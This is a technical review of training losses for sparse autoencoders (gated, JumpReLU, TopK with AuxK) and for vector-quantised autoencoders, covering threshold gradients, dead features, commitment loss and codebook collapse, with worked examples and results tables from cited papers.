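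**Unfreezing the decoder.** Letting the auxiliary term also update the decoder made the results worse, which supports shielding the decoder from the L1 penalty. The two-feature example suggests a possible cause. When both features shrink by the same amount $e$, the leftover error is $e(d_1 + d_2)$. Since the decoder directions can't get longer, an unfrozen decoder would reduce this error by turning the directions of features that often occur together towards each other. The ablation did not measure whether this happened. It also did not test whether the gate learns the right thresholds, because the auxiliary task trained the gate in both versions.

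Setting every $r_i$ to zero removes the rescaling factor, so the two paths can differ only by a shift. This lowered performance slightly. The drop may have been small because an isolated feature shrinks by a constant $\lambda/2$ regardless of its size, which a shift alone can undo.

**Untying the encoders.** Giving each path its own encoder directions made the autoencoder more flexible but slightly worse. Sharing the directions therefore does no visible harm, even though the L1 penalty acts on them. Sharing may help because the main reconstruction loss then also trains the gate's directions. It's equally possible that the extra weights made training harder, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

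In a control called "rescale and shift", Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained an ordinary autoencoder, froze it, and learned only a new scale and shift for the size of each active feature. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to the gated version. Most of the gated version's benefit must therefore come from the parts the control held fixed, which are the encoder and decoder directions and the choice of which features are active. The result also addresses jacob_drori's proposal, which is similar to this control but has no shift.

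Rajamanoharan and colleagues also tested the decoders separately by discarding the trained encoders and using a search algorithm to choose features for each input from the decoder's directions. At most levels of sparsity, the decoders from gated autoencoders performed slightly better than ordinary ones. But the best ordinary decoder, trained with about 99 active features, was comparable to the best gated one, trained with about 20. Better decoder directions therefore explain only part of the improvement.

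The ablations don't include the experiment Marks asked about, removing the auxiliary term altogether. Shah answered with an argument based on the gradients. The ablations also don't compare the auxiliary task with another way of training the gate, so we can't tell from them how much harm its unintended objective does.

### Frozen-decoder tasks in 2026

Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the missing experiment on a variant of the method. Ordinary features can't be negative, so a pair of opposites such as "pressure too high" and "pressure too low" takes up two features. In their version, one feature can take either sign. Its gate opens when the score is above an upper threshold or below a lower one, and the auxiliary task reconstructs the input from how far each score passes its threshold.

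Without the auxiliary term, training on the MLP outputs of Pythia-1B left only about two features active per input instead of the intended 64. 98% of the features were dead, compared with 0.8% when the term was included. The reconstructions recovered only 27% of the increase in the language model's loss caused by setting those activations to zero. This result is close to the total closure of the gate that Shah predicted. It confirms that the gate needs a reconstruction signal, although a different signal might work as well or better.

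Their version also separates the tasks more strictly. The encoder reuses the decoder's directions, and a stop-gradient keeps the gate's losses from changing them. The sparsity and auxiliary losses can therefore adjust only each gate's scale, bias and thresholds, whereas in the original design they also change the encoder directions.

The sign-aware version had half as many features as a standard gated autoencoder. With 64 features active per input, it explained nearly the same share of the variance at six test sites (from 0.008 less to 0.022 more), and its share of dead features was 0.35 to 0.82 lower. A blinded audit found that the positive and negative sides of a feature rarely had identifiable opposite meanings, so the saving in features comes mainly from packing two features into one.

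The gate still caused instability. At full width, reconstruction collapsed on the residual stream of SmolLM3-3B, beginning at the step where the thresholds started to train. Wieciech and colleagues ruled out the weight of the auxiliary term as the cause. Runs that reset the thresholds of dead features did not collapse.

In *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) kept the frozen decoder but used the auxiliary task for a different purpose, to turn on features that would otherwise stay off. They trained gated autoencoders on the activations of an image classifier trained on more than 100,000 pictures of neurons, some grown from the cells of people with Parkinson's disease. The main reconstruction loss trains the gate through a straight-through estimator, with the slope of a sigmoid as the pseudo-derivative.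 For each input, the auxiliary task takes the 32 closed features with the largest magnitudes and uses them to reconstruct the input through the frozen decoder. The auxiliary loss has a weight of about 0.03.

This adds a different unintended objective. The target is the whole input, not just the part the active features missed, so the task rewards closed features for duplicating what the open ones already do. The task's small weight limits this effect. In an autoencoder with 4,096 features, 3,970 stayed alive.

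That autoencoder had 7.6 active features on average, and the mean overlap between its decoder directions was 0.082. These figures are close to the eight-feature case above, in which the L1 threshold was well below the L0 threshold. The comparison is rough because the mean overlap covers the whole dictionary rather than only the features that are active together.

Sometimes the auxiliary task should train the decoder too. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) uses an auxiliary task to revive dead features in autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features. The task fits up to 256 dead features to the error left by the active ones. A stop-gradient on that error keeps the task from changing the active features' reconstruction, but the task still trains the dead features' decoder directions. A dead feature may have a useless direction,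 which the task could not improve if the decoder were frozen.

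## Learning the threshold directly in sparse autoencoders

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues dropped the auxiliary reconstruction task and trained the JumpReLU threshold itself. JumpReLU takes the encoder's score for a feature, called its pre-activation $z$, and passes it on unchanged if it exceeds a threshold $\theta$. Otherwise it outputs zero. Each feature has its own threshold, and the loss is

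$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of active features}).$$

This loss has no L1 penalty, so it causes no shrinkage. But $\theta$ appears only inside step functions, so on any single example both terms have zero gradient with respect to $\theta$ almost everywhere.

### The slope of the expected loss

Suppose training raises one feature's threshold from $\theta$ to $\theta + \delta$. The feature's output changes only on examples whose pre-activation lies between those two values, where it drops from about $\theta$ to zero. These examples make up a share $p(\theta)\,\delta$ of the data, where $p$ is the density of the pre-activations.

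Let $r$ be what is left of the input after subtracting the decoder's bias and the contributions of all the other active features. The squared error is $\lVert r - \theta d\rVert^2$ with the feature on and $\lVert r \rVert^2$ with it off. Since the direction $d$ has length 1, switching the feature off raises the error by $2\theta\, d\cdot r - \theta^2$. It also saves $\lambda$. The slope of the expected loss is therefore

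$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[L]}{\partial \theta} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[2\theta\, d \cdot r - \theta^2 \,\big|\, z = \theta\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p(\theta).$$

The threshold settles where dropping the feature increases the reconstruction error by as much as it reduces the sparsity penalty. For a feature that appears alone and whose size the encoder measures correctly, $d \cdot r = \theta$, so $\theta^2 = \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.04$, the threshold is 0.2, the same as under the L0 rule for features without overlap in the previous section.

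To estimate this slope from a batch, Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a straight-through estimator with two pseudo-derivatives with respect to $\theta$:

$$-\frac{\theta}{\varepsilon} K\!\left(\frac{z-\theta}{\varepsilon}\right) \text{ for JumpReLU}, \qquad -\frac{1}{\varepsilon} K\!\left(\frac{z-\theta}{\varepsilon}\right) \text{ for the step in the penalty}.$$

The kernel $K$ is 1 when its input lies between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$ and 0 otherwise, so an example counts only if its pre-activation is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the threshold. The derivative of the squared error with respect to the feature's output is $-2\,d\cdot(x - \hat x)$. Multiplying by the pseudo-derivatives and averaging over $N$ examples gives

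$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(2\theta\, d\cdot(x_n - \hat x_n) - \lambda\big)\, K\!\left(\frac{z_n - \theta}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

This is a kernel density estimate. Statisticians estimate a density at a point by counting the samples in a small window around it and dividing by the window's width. Here the estimate also weights each sample by the change in loss at the threshold.

Those weights are correct only on average. Just below the threshold, the feature is off, so $x - \hat x$ equals $r$ and the error part of the weight is $2\theta\, d\cdot r$. Just above it, the feature is on and the error part is about $2\theta\, d\cdot r - 2\theta^2$. The true change, $2\theta\, d\cdot r - \theta^2$, is halfway between the two, so the average is correct only if examples come equally from both sides.

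### Choosing the bandwidth

The window's width $\varepsilon$, called the bandwidth, controls a tradeoff between noise and bias. Suppose a single feature's size is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the encoder measures it exactly, and $\lambda = 0.04$. If the threshold is currently 0.22, the true slope is $0.22^2 - 0.04 = 0.0084$, so training should lower the threshold towards 0.2. The table shows what batches of 4,096 examples would give.

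| Bandwidth | Examples in the window | Average estimate of the slope | Typical random error in one batch | Where the threshold settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4 | 0.0083 | 0.0243 | 0.200 |
| 0.01 | 41 | 0.0079 | 0.0077 | 0.201 |
| 0.1 | 410 | 0.0029 | 0.0021 | 0.213 |
| 0.4 | 1,638 | −0.0136 | 0.0008 | 0.256 |

At the narrowest bandwidth, the estimate is almost unbiased, but its random error is about three times the slope. At the widest, the estimate is precise but has the wrong sign. A wide window includes features well below the threshold, and leaving these out adds little reconstruction error, so the estimate overstates the benefit of raising the threshold. The noise averages out over many batches, but the bias remains and trains the model to drop features that are worth keeping.

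Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that a bandwidth of $\varepsilon = 0.001$ worked well across models, layers and sites. They scale the activation vectors to a mean squared length of 1, so this value isn't comparable with the bandwidths in the table. Changing the kernel's shape made little difference. They use the same bandwidth for every feature, but Rajamanoharan noted in a later forum comment that a single value is too wide for some features. Fixing this would require a reliable way to adapt the bandwidth during training.

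### What the sparsity penalty leaves untrained

The L0 penalty trains only the thresholds. Raising a pre-activation slightly has the same effect on whether its feature is active as lowering the threshold by the same amount, so the expected loss also has a gradient with respect to the encoder's weights. The published method sets this part of the gradient to zero, so the encoder and decoder learn only to reconstruct the input.

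Rajamanoharan and colleagues consider this "not necessarily a problem", but it means training doesn't follow the gradient of the stated loss. Suppose a feature has a pre-activation of 0.3 both on inputs where it is valuable and on inputs where it is nearly useless. No threshold can separate these cases. Changing the encoder to lower the pre-activation where the feature isn't needed would separate them, but the sparsity penalty gives the encoder no gradient towards that change.

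### Comparison on Gemma 2 9B

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google. They used activations from the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs at three depths, and trained each autoencoder on 8 billion tokens. They compared JumpReLU with gated autoencoders and with TopK, which keeps the $k$ highest-scoring features on every input.

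At equal sparsity, replacing the model's activations with JumpReLU reconstructions raised its prediction loss less than replacing them with gated reconstructions did. JumpReLU matched TopK or did slightly better. It also took less compute to train, because it needs neither the gated version's second decoding nor TopK's partial sorting.

They tried two versions of the gated autoencoder. The original needed periodic reinitialisation of dead features, and around 40% of its features at layer 20 were still dead. A modified version weighted the L1 penalty by the length of each decoder direction and let the auxiliary task update the decoder. It traded sparsity against accuracy about as well as the original, without any reinitialisation. Unfreezing the decoder had made results worse in the earlier ablation on GELU-1L, so the harm may depend on the form of the penalty. Because the modified version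 made both changes at once, this comparison can't separate their effects.

Five people rated 405 features without knowing which type of autoencoder each came from, and the three types received similar scores. In an automated test, Gemini Flash wrote an explanation of each feature and used it to predict the feature's activations. JumpReLU features scored slightly higher than gated ones. A JumpReLU autoencoder with random weights scored much lower but clearly above zero, so part of any such score comes from patterns that can be found without training.

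### Features that are active on many tokens

JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders had more features that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated autoencoders did, and these features tended to be harder to interpret. They always made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or fewer than about 79 features. Even so, 70 such features would account for at least seven of the active features on an average token. However, Gated autoencoders had as many features that fire on over 1% of tokens as JumpReLU autoencoders, and sometimes considerably more.

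Averaged over the data, the L0 penalty equals $\lambda$ times the sum of the features' frequencies, so it doesn't penalize very frequent features disproportionately. One feature that fires on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as 500 features that each fire on one token in a thousand.

In a footnote, Rajamanoharan and colleagues raised the possibility that gated autoencoders are already close to the best trade-off available to any autoencoder without very frequent features. If so, JumpReLU's advantage in their comparison would come largely from using very frequent features, and training the threshold directly would have gained little over the auxiliary task.

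Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in a Google DeepMind research update from March 2025, tested a penalty that bears on this. With $p_i$ for the frequency of feature $i$ and $p_0$ for a chosen frequency scale, it has the form

$$\lambda \sum_i p_i \left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right).$$

This penalty is close to the ordinary L0 penalty for rare features, but it grows with the square of the frequency for features whose frequency is well above $p_0$. On layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, it removed the very frequent features and left the rest of the frequency distribution almost unchanged. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with standard JumpReLU but still compared favourably with TopK and gated autoencoders.

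This result appears to count against the footnote's suggestion but doesn't rule it out, because the penalty also rewards splitting one feature into several that fire less often. With $p_0 = 0.1$, a feature that fires on half of all tokens incurs a penalty of $3.0\lambda$. If five features divide its activations evenly, so that each fires on a tenth of tokens, their total penalty is $1.0\lambda$, even if each is as hard to interpret as the original. Smith and colleagues warned that their penalty might cause such splitting, and added that the same could be happening in gated autoencoders.

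When Smith and colleagues weighted each feature's interpretability score by how often the feature fires, the new penalty tended to beat standard JumpReLU, but gated autoencoders seemed best when few features were active. Without the weighting, there was no clear pattern.

It's also unclear whether very frequent features are a fault. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the update that describes the penalty, suggested that these features might be axes of a space the language model uses on most tokens. If so, splitting them would raise interpretability scores while moving the autoencoder further from the model's real features. One of the researchers replied that this was "pretty plausible".

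*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* gives some support to that view. Most of these features have a partner that points in the opposite direction and never fires at the same time. Autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different individual features that span the same subspace. An artefact of training would be less likely to recur across runs. The opposite pairs also make sense if the model stores a signed quantity there, because representing one takes two ordinary features.

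McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, nevertheless penalised frequent features in a large public release of autoencoders for the Gemma 3 models. An aggressive version of the penalty eliminated every feature with a frequency above 10% in the residual-stream autoencoders they examined. In their automated tests, more frequent features were only slightly less interpretable.

Their main sparsity penalty aims for a chosen number of active features $L^\star$:

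$$\lambda\, \frac{2}{L^\star}\big(\lVert f(x)\rVert_0 - L^\star\big)^2,$$

where $\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$ is the number of features active on input $x$. Written this way, for each input separately, the penalty also discourages variation between inputs. If half the tokens use 40 features and half use 60, the average is exactly on a target of 50, yet every token pays for missing it by 10. JumpReLU can normally spend more features on complicated tokens than on simple ones, and this penalty discourages it from doing so.

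### TopK and the loss for dead features

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used TopK to remove the sparsity penalty. Their main loss is the reconstruction error alone, and the designer sets the number of active features by choosing $k$. To check for shrinkage, they kept the selected features fixed and searched for activation sizes that improved the reconstruction. The sizes rose on average in ordinary L1 autoencoders but not in TopK ones.

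A fixed $k$ makes the autoencoder use $k$ features for every token, even when fewer would do, which Gao and colleagues call "likely suboptimal". Training also fits the autoencoder to that value of $k$. As they kept more features at test time than during training, reconstruction improved slightly at first and then became substantially worse. Adding a second reconstruction loss, computed with $4k$ features and given an eighth of the weight, fixed this but made reconstruction with $k$ features slightly less accurate.

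A feature that never reaches the top $k$ gets no gradient from the main loss, so TopK autoencoders still need an auxiliary loss. Gao and colleagues call theirs AuxK.

1. Mark a feature as dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens.
2. Compute the main reconstruction's error, $e = x - \hat x$.
3. Take the $k_{\text{aux}}$ dead features with the highest scores and decode them to get $\hat e$.
4. Add $\alpha \lVert e - \hat e \rVert^2$ to the main loss.

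They typically set $\alpha$ to 1/32 and $k_{\text{aux}}$ to a power of two near half the activation's length, such as 512 for GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 entries. AuxK reuses the encoder's output, so it adds only about 10% to the compute.

The gated autoencoder's auxiliary task trains the gate to reconstruct the whole input, whereas AuxK trains dead features to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. That error need not correspond to a missing concept. If the active features underestimate a common concept by a tenth, the error points along that concept's direction, and a dead feature can reduce the AuxK loss by duplicating it. AuxK also trains dead features in large groups, so 512 of them can together account for much of a 768-dimensional error without any one being useful alone. A revived feature, however, must compete for one of perhaps 32 places among the active features.

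In an ablation on GPT-2 small, with 2 million features and $k = 32$, Gao and colleagues varied AuxK and the encoder's starting weights. With no countermeasure, up to 90% of features died. Most of the reduction in dead features came from combining AuxK with an encoder initialized as the transpose of the decoder, so that each feature initially detects the direction it writes. With these measures, only 7% of features were dead in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million features and ran on GPT-4's activations. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues added AuxK to their TopK autoencoders, reconstruction improved slightly at a given sparsity. Any harm AuxK does to the main loss is thus smaller than its benefit, but neither experiment tested whether the revived features represent anything meaningful.

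Counting dead features can also overstate how much of the dictionary is in use. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a TopK baseline with AuxK on GELU-1L, with 2,048 features and $k = 256$. Over a million tokens, 99.3% of the features fired at least once, but 75.4% fired at less than a tenth of the rate they would have if all features fired equally often. AuxK trains only features that count as dead, so it doesn't help those that fire occasionally.

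Such results can transfer poorly from one model to another. Ghost grads, Anthropic's forerunner to AuxK, greatly improved autoencoders for one-layer models but made little difference in early experiments on larger ones, according to an update in the Transformer Circuits Thread. Anthropic's researchers also found a bug in their implementation, and fixing it made the training loss worse.

### Anthropic's changes to JumpReLU

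In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), the January notes describe a version of JumpReLU that changes most of the original's choices. It replaces the L0 penalty with

$$\lambda_S \sum_i \tanh\big(4\, f_i \lVert d_i \rVert\big),$$

where $f_i$ is the feature's activation and $\lVert d_i\rVert$ the length of its decoder direction. The hyperbolic tangent rises steeply and then levels off at 1. With a direction of length 1, an activation of 0.1 costs $0.38\lambda_S$, and anything above 1 costs almost exactly $\lambda_S$. Strong features therefore pay a fixed price, as under L0, while weak ones still feel an L1-like pull towards zero. Unlike an L0 count, this penalty has an ordinary gradient that reaches the encoder.

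The notes also say that the straight-through gradient reaches all the weights, not just the thresholds. But their formulas give the pre-activation its ordinary slope, so they don't show how this happens.

The bandwidth is 2 instead of 0.001, but the two values are on different scales. Anthropic scales activation vectors of $n$ entries to an average length of $\sqrt n$. For 4,096 entries that length is 64, so a bandwidth of 2 corresponds to about 0.03 on the original scale, still about 30 times wider. By the reasoning above, the wider bandwidth should give steadier but more biased estimates.

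To reduce the number of dead features, the recipe adds a small penalty for every feature that does not fire on an input. Each feature is inactive on nearly all inputs, so the penalty applies almost every time and its coefficient is only $3 \times 10^{-6}$. The penalty encourages features to fire regardless of what they would contribute, whereas AuxK trains dead features to explain part of the reconstruction error.

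Anthropic's researchers found the penalty "extremely helpful" against dead features but had not extensively ablated their choices. The forum post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* recommends the method to people who have given up on JumpReLU, but notes that it was published without sample code, benchmarks or a theoretical justification. According to the post, most practitioners preferred BatchTopK, which keeps the highest scores across a batch so that the number of active features can vary between tokens.

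### When noise moves the sparsity level

TopK fixes the number of active features by construction, while JumpReLU has to reach its target through training. Baker and Li found conditions under which JumpReLU misses its target, which was 256 active features in their experiments. They added random noise to each pre-activation before the threshold or top-k step and let the model learn the noise level from different starting values.

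| Starting noise level | Active features, JumpReLU | Variance explained, JumpReLU | Variance explained, TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 270 | 0.921 | 0.900 |
| 0.050 | 270 | 0.785 | 0.749 |
| 0.135 | 268 | 0.707 | 0.611 |
| 0.223 | 331 | 0.635 | 0.471 |
| 0.368 | 203 | 0.467 | 0.351 |
| 0.607 | 122 | 0.340 | 0.252 |

JumpReLU had 30% more active features than the target under moderate noise, but less than half the target number under strong noise. Baker and Li attribute the shortfall to the noise pushing pre-activations below their thresholds faster than the sparsity loss could lower the thresholds.

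TopK kept exactly 256 features, but which ones it kept varied between runs on the same token. In one model with a starting level of 0.223, the features selected in both of two runs made up 10.9% of those selected in either, compared with 6.7% for random selection. Ordinary autoencoders have no such noise, so the experiment is a stress test, and it covers one small model. But it shows that stating a sparsity target in the loss doesn't guarantee that a trained threshold will meet it.

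### Budgets that are too small or too large

A sparsity target may encourage the wrong features even when an autoencoder meets it. Suppose concepts A and B have size 1 and point at right angles to each other, and the dictionary has room for two features. It can store A and B separately, or A and a blend that points halfway between A and B. The table gives the lowest possible loss on each kind of input.

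| Input | One feature allowed: separate | One feature allowed: blend | L0 price of 0.04: separate | L0 price of 0.04: blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| A and B together | 1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| B alone | 0 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.54 |

With a budget of one feature, the blend is better if B appears with A more than half as often as B appears alone. With a budget of two, separate features reconstruct everything and the blend has no advantage. Under the L0 penalty, the blend is better only if B is at least 12.5 times as common with A as without. A tight budget favors mixing concepts that often occur together, and an L0 penalty does so more weakly. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, relay a similar argument about L1 penalties and say that newer designs have eased the problem somewhat. McDougall and colleagues still list as an open question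 whether autoencoders on real language models learn such combinations, as they do in toy models.

A small budget can also split one concept across many features. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, study concepts that need several dimensions, such as the months, which form a ring in some language models. They prove that if a concept occupies $m$ dimensions and at most $k < m$ features can be active, the number of directions needed to reconstruct it within an error $\eta$ grows at least in proportion to

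$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\right)^{(m-k)/k}.$$

For a four-dimensional concept with one active feature, halving the permitted error multiplies this lower bound by eight. With two active features, the bound only doubles. With four active features, four directions are enough for a perfect reconstruction.

A large budget causes a different problem. As $k$ approaches the number of entries in the activation vector, almost any set of directions can reconstruct the input, so the main loss no longer favours meaningful ones. Gao and colleagues tested for known concepts, such as sentiment or language, with 61 classification tasks and scored each autoencoder by its best single feature for each task. On GPT-2 small, scores improved as $k$ grew, then fell, and were poor at $k = 512$. This fits the idea that a budget can be too small or too large, although the tasks don't measure whether the weaker features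 mixed concepts, split them or missed them.

Synthetic data allows a more direct check, because researchers know the true features. In one such test, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features.

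## Codebook and commitment losses in vector quantisation

Vector quantisation represents a vector with a single code from a learned list called the codebook, whereas a sparse autoencoder uses a handful of features. An encoder first turns each patch of an image, or each slice of a recording, into a vector. The quantiser replaces that vector with the nearest code, and a decoder rebuilds the input from the codes. Since every code has a number, the input becomes a string of tokens that a second model can learn to generate, as a language model generates text. Many image, audio and video generators are built on this kind of tokeniser.

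The standard design is the VQ-VAE, which van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017) introduced in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*. One of their models encoded a 128 × 128 colour image as a 32 × 32 grid of codes from a codebook of 512, using about 43 times fewer bits than the pixels.

Picking the nearest code is a discrete choice. Van den Oord and colleagues first tried replacing it with a continuous relaxation, but when they trained from scratch, the decoder always learned to invert the relaxation, so no real quantisation took place. They used a straight-through estimator and two extra losses instead.

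### The three terms of the loss

Let $z$ be the encoder's output, $e$ the nearest code, and $\text{sg}$ a stop-gradient. With squared error as the reconstruction loss, the full loss is

$$\lVert x - \hat x(e) \rVert^2 + \lVert \text{sg}(z) - e \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert z - \text{sg}(e) \rVert^2.$$

- **Reconstruction.** This term trains the decoder in the ordinary way. It trains the encoder through a copied gradient: whatever gradient arrives at the decoder's input goes unchanged to the encoder's output. The copy bypasses the codes, so they learn nothing from this term.
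- **Codebook loss.** The second term moves the chosen code towards the encoder's output. The stop-gradient holds the encoder still.
- **Commitment loss.** The third term moves the encoder's output towards the chosen code and holds the code still.

The last two terms measure the same distance, but separating them lets designers choose how fast the codebook vectors and the encoder outputs each move. Van den Oord and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.25 and found that results did not vary for values between 0.1 and 2.0.

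The commitment loss was added because reconstruction alone doesn't constrain the scale of the encoder's outputs. If the encoder learns faster than the codes, its outputs can keep growing while the codes lag behind. *Unsupervised speech representation learning using WaveNet autoencoders* (2019) also says that training can diverge in this way without the commitment loss.

### Two codes on a line

Suppose the codes sit at 1 and 2, the decoder outputs the code it receives, and the correct output for some input is 1.8. The copied gradient is $2(e - 1.8)$ and the commitment gradient is $2\beta(z - e)$. With $\beta = 0.25$:

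| Encoder output | Nearest code | Reconstruction loss | Copied gradient | Commitment gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.64 | −1.6 | −0.1 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.64 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 1 | 0.64 | −1.6 | +0.2 |
| 1.6 | 2 | 0.04 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 0.04 | +0.4 | +0.25 |

The copied gradient is the same for every output that shares a code. An output of 1.4 needs a small change to reach the better code and an output of 0.8 needs a larger one, but both get a gradient of −1.6. Past the boundary at 1.5 the gradient changes sign, so an output of 1.6 moves back towards the worse code.

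The commitment loss has the same form as the damping term for quantised weights, and it has the same effects when the codes are fixed. Here the output settles on the side of code 2 when $\beta$ is between 0.4 and 1.6. A smaller $\beta$ lets it oscillate, and a larger one can trap it at code 1.

At $\beta = 1$ the two gradients add up to $2(z - 1.8)$, the same gradient an autoencoder without a quantiser would receive. The commitment loss can therefore restore information about position that is lost when the gradient is copied, as well as fixing the scale.

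### What the commitment loss rewards

The commitment loss rewards encoder outputs that are easy to quantise, whether or not they carry information. An encoder that gave the same vector for every image would bring both the codebook and commitment losses to zero once a code reached that vector. Halving all the outputs and codes would cut both losses to a quarter, and the decoder could compensate by doubling its input weights. Only the reconstruction term rewards outputs for carrying information, and its gradient is distorted when it reaches the encoder.

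Zhao, Karagodin and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous First, Discrete Later*, traced a loss of information to this pressure. An ordinary autoencoder learns the directions in which its data vary one after another, strongest first. Suppose the codes don't yet differ along some weak direction. Let $u$ be the encoder's weight for writing that direction and $v$ the decoder's weight for reading it. In their simplified linear model with an ideal quantiser, $u$ changes at a rate proportional to

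$$v - \beta u.$$

The copied gradient contributes $v$, and the commitment loss contributes $-\beta u$ because it treats any spread along this direction as quantisation error. The decoder gets no signal to change $v$, since the codes it receives never vary along that direction. With $\beta = 1$ and equal weights ($u = v$), neither weight changes and the direction stays frozen. As the stronger directions grow, they use up the codebook's limited capacity and more weak directions freeze. With $\beta = 0.25$, $u$ can rise to four times $v$, which may or may not be enough for the codes to start separating along that direction.

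Zhao and colleagues tested the idea on VQGAN, a widely used image tokeniser, with 20,000 training images. They measured effective dimension, the number of directions needed to account for 99% of the variance among the codes. They also measured rFID, which is lower when the statistics of reconstructed images better match those of real images. Each cell below gives results for 1,024, 16,384 and 65,536 codes. "Resets" means that the codebook starts from clusters of encoder outputs and that training moves unused codes to the positions of current outputs.

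| Training | Codes used (%) | Effective dimension | rFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.25 | 82.7 / 8.0 / 2.2 | 2 / 2 / 2 | 87.8 / 81.0 / 83.6 |
| β = 0 | 3.7 / 0.3 / 0.0 | 248 / 253 / 254 | 161.4 / 300.1 / 368.2 |
| β = 0.25, resets | 100 / 99.9 / 47.0 | 3 / 3 / 5 | 74.2 / 69.7 / 67.9 |
| β = 0, resets | 99.8 / 99.8 / 98.6 | 22 / 5 / 5 | 78.0 / 61.3 / 54.5 |
| β = 0.25, resets, warm-up | 100 / 99.8 / 97.0 | 19 / 17 / 18 | 61.3 / 50.6 / 43.9 |

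Removing the commitment loss without using resets failed badly. The high dimensions in that row come from unused codes that stayed at their random starting positions.

With resets, the commitment loss did more harm than good in the two larger codebooks. Removing it lowered rFID from 69.7 to 61.3 with 16,384 codes, although nearly all the codes were in use either way. But the effective dimension rose only to 5, so the recovery of frozen directions that the theory predicts can explain little of the gain. Zhao and colleagues suggest that real codes adapt too slowly to follow an unconstrained encoder.

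The last row keeps the commitment loss but starts it later. The model trains as an ordinary autoencoder for the first 40,000 of 100,000 steps, so the weak directions have time to grow before quantisation begins. At every codebook size, this did better than removing the loss.

Warm-up also helped WavTokenizer, a speech tokeniser, use a larger codebook. Ordinary training used every code in a codebook of 4,096 but only 8.4% of the codes in one of 16,384, while training with warm-up used every code in both. With 4,096 codes, however, warm-up made speech quality slightly worse. The runs with warm-up also scaled the threshold for resetting a code to the size of the codebook, which the ordinary runs did not, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of warm-up.

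### Why codes fall out of use

A code learns only when it is the nearest one to some encoder output. If the outputs in the two-code example all lie between 0.5 and 2.5, a third code at 5 gets no gradient from any of the three terms. Like a dead feature, it stays unused unless an output moves close enough to make it the nearest code. When most codes are unused, the codebook has collapsed. Larger codebooks make collapse worse. In *Channel-wise Vector Quantization* (2026), enlarging an ordinary codebook cut the share of codes in use from 20.3% to 1.1% and barely improved reconstruction.

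Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2023), in *Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator*, tracked codebook collapse in ResNet-18, an image classifier, after inserting a quantiser with 1,024 codes in the middle of the network. They initialised the codes at the centres of clusters of encoder outputs, so all of them were in use at the start. After a single update fewer than half were active, and within 16 updates the share was approaching 1%. The encoder's outputs had shifted and the chosen codes had followed them, while the other codes had stayed where they were.

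The mismatch also makes the copied gradient worse, because the decoder's gradient at a distant code gives little information about the gradient at the encoder's actual output. Huh and colleagues measured this error by comparing the encoder's gradients with and without the quantiser. The error rose sharply during the collapse. It then fell towards zero as the encoder learned to match the few remaining codes, so a small gradient error can be a symptom of collapse.

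They tested four changes, alone and together:

- **Shared shift and scale.** Every code is a private vector multiplied by a common scale and moved by a common shift. When a chosen code's gradient changes the scale or shift, the unused codes move too.
- **Synchronised codes.** Each chosen code also takes a small step along the main loss's gradient, so that it anticipates where the encoder is going.
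- **Alternating updates.** Training first fits the codes to the encoder's outputs, then updates the rest of the network.
- **Replacement.** A code that goes unused for 20 steps moves to a randomly chosen encoder output.

The table gives classification accuracy on 100 classes of photographs. The perplexity, in brackets, is the number of codes that would give the same entropy if the model used them equally often.

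| Change | AlexNet | ResNet-18 | Small vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% (11) | 64.1% (32) | 48.6% (113) |
| Shared shift and scale | 55.7% (648) | 70.4% (300) | 52.8% (299) |
| Synchronised codes | 49.2% (11) | 66.0% (60) | 51.3% (89) |
| Alternating updates | 52.8% (66) | 67.5% (54) | 53.1% (96) |
| Replacement | 54.4% (658) | 68.1% (335) | 54.4% (599) |
| All four | 57.9% (754) | 71.0% (307) | 56.7% (592) |

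Idle codes cause only part of the damage. On the vision transformer, alternating updates raised accuracy by 4.5 points even though the model spread its outputs over slightly fewer codes. The gain must therefore come from something else, most likely a better match between each output and its code.

Heavy use of the codebook does not guarantee a good model either. On photographs of faces, a method that samples its codes at random reached a perplexity of 769 with a reconstruction error of 9.17 (in thousandths). A VQ-VAE that rescaled all its vectors to the same length had a lower error, 6.49, with a perplexity of only 189.

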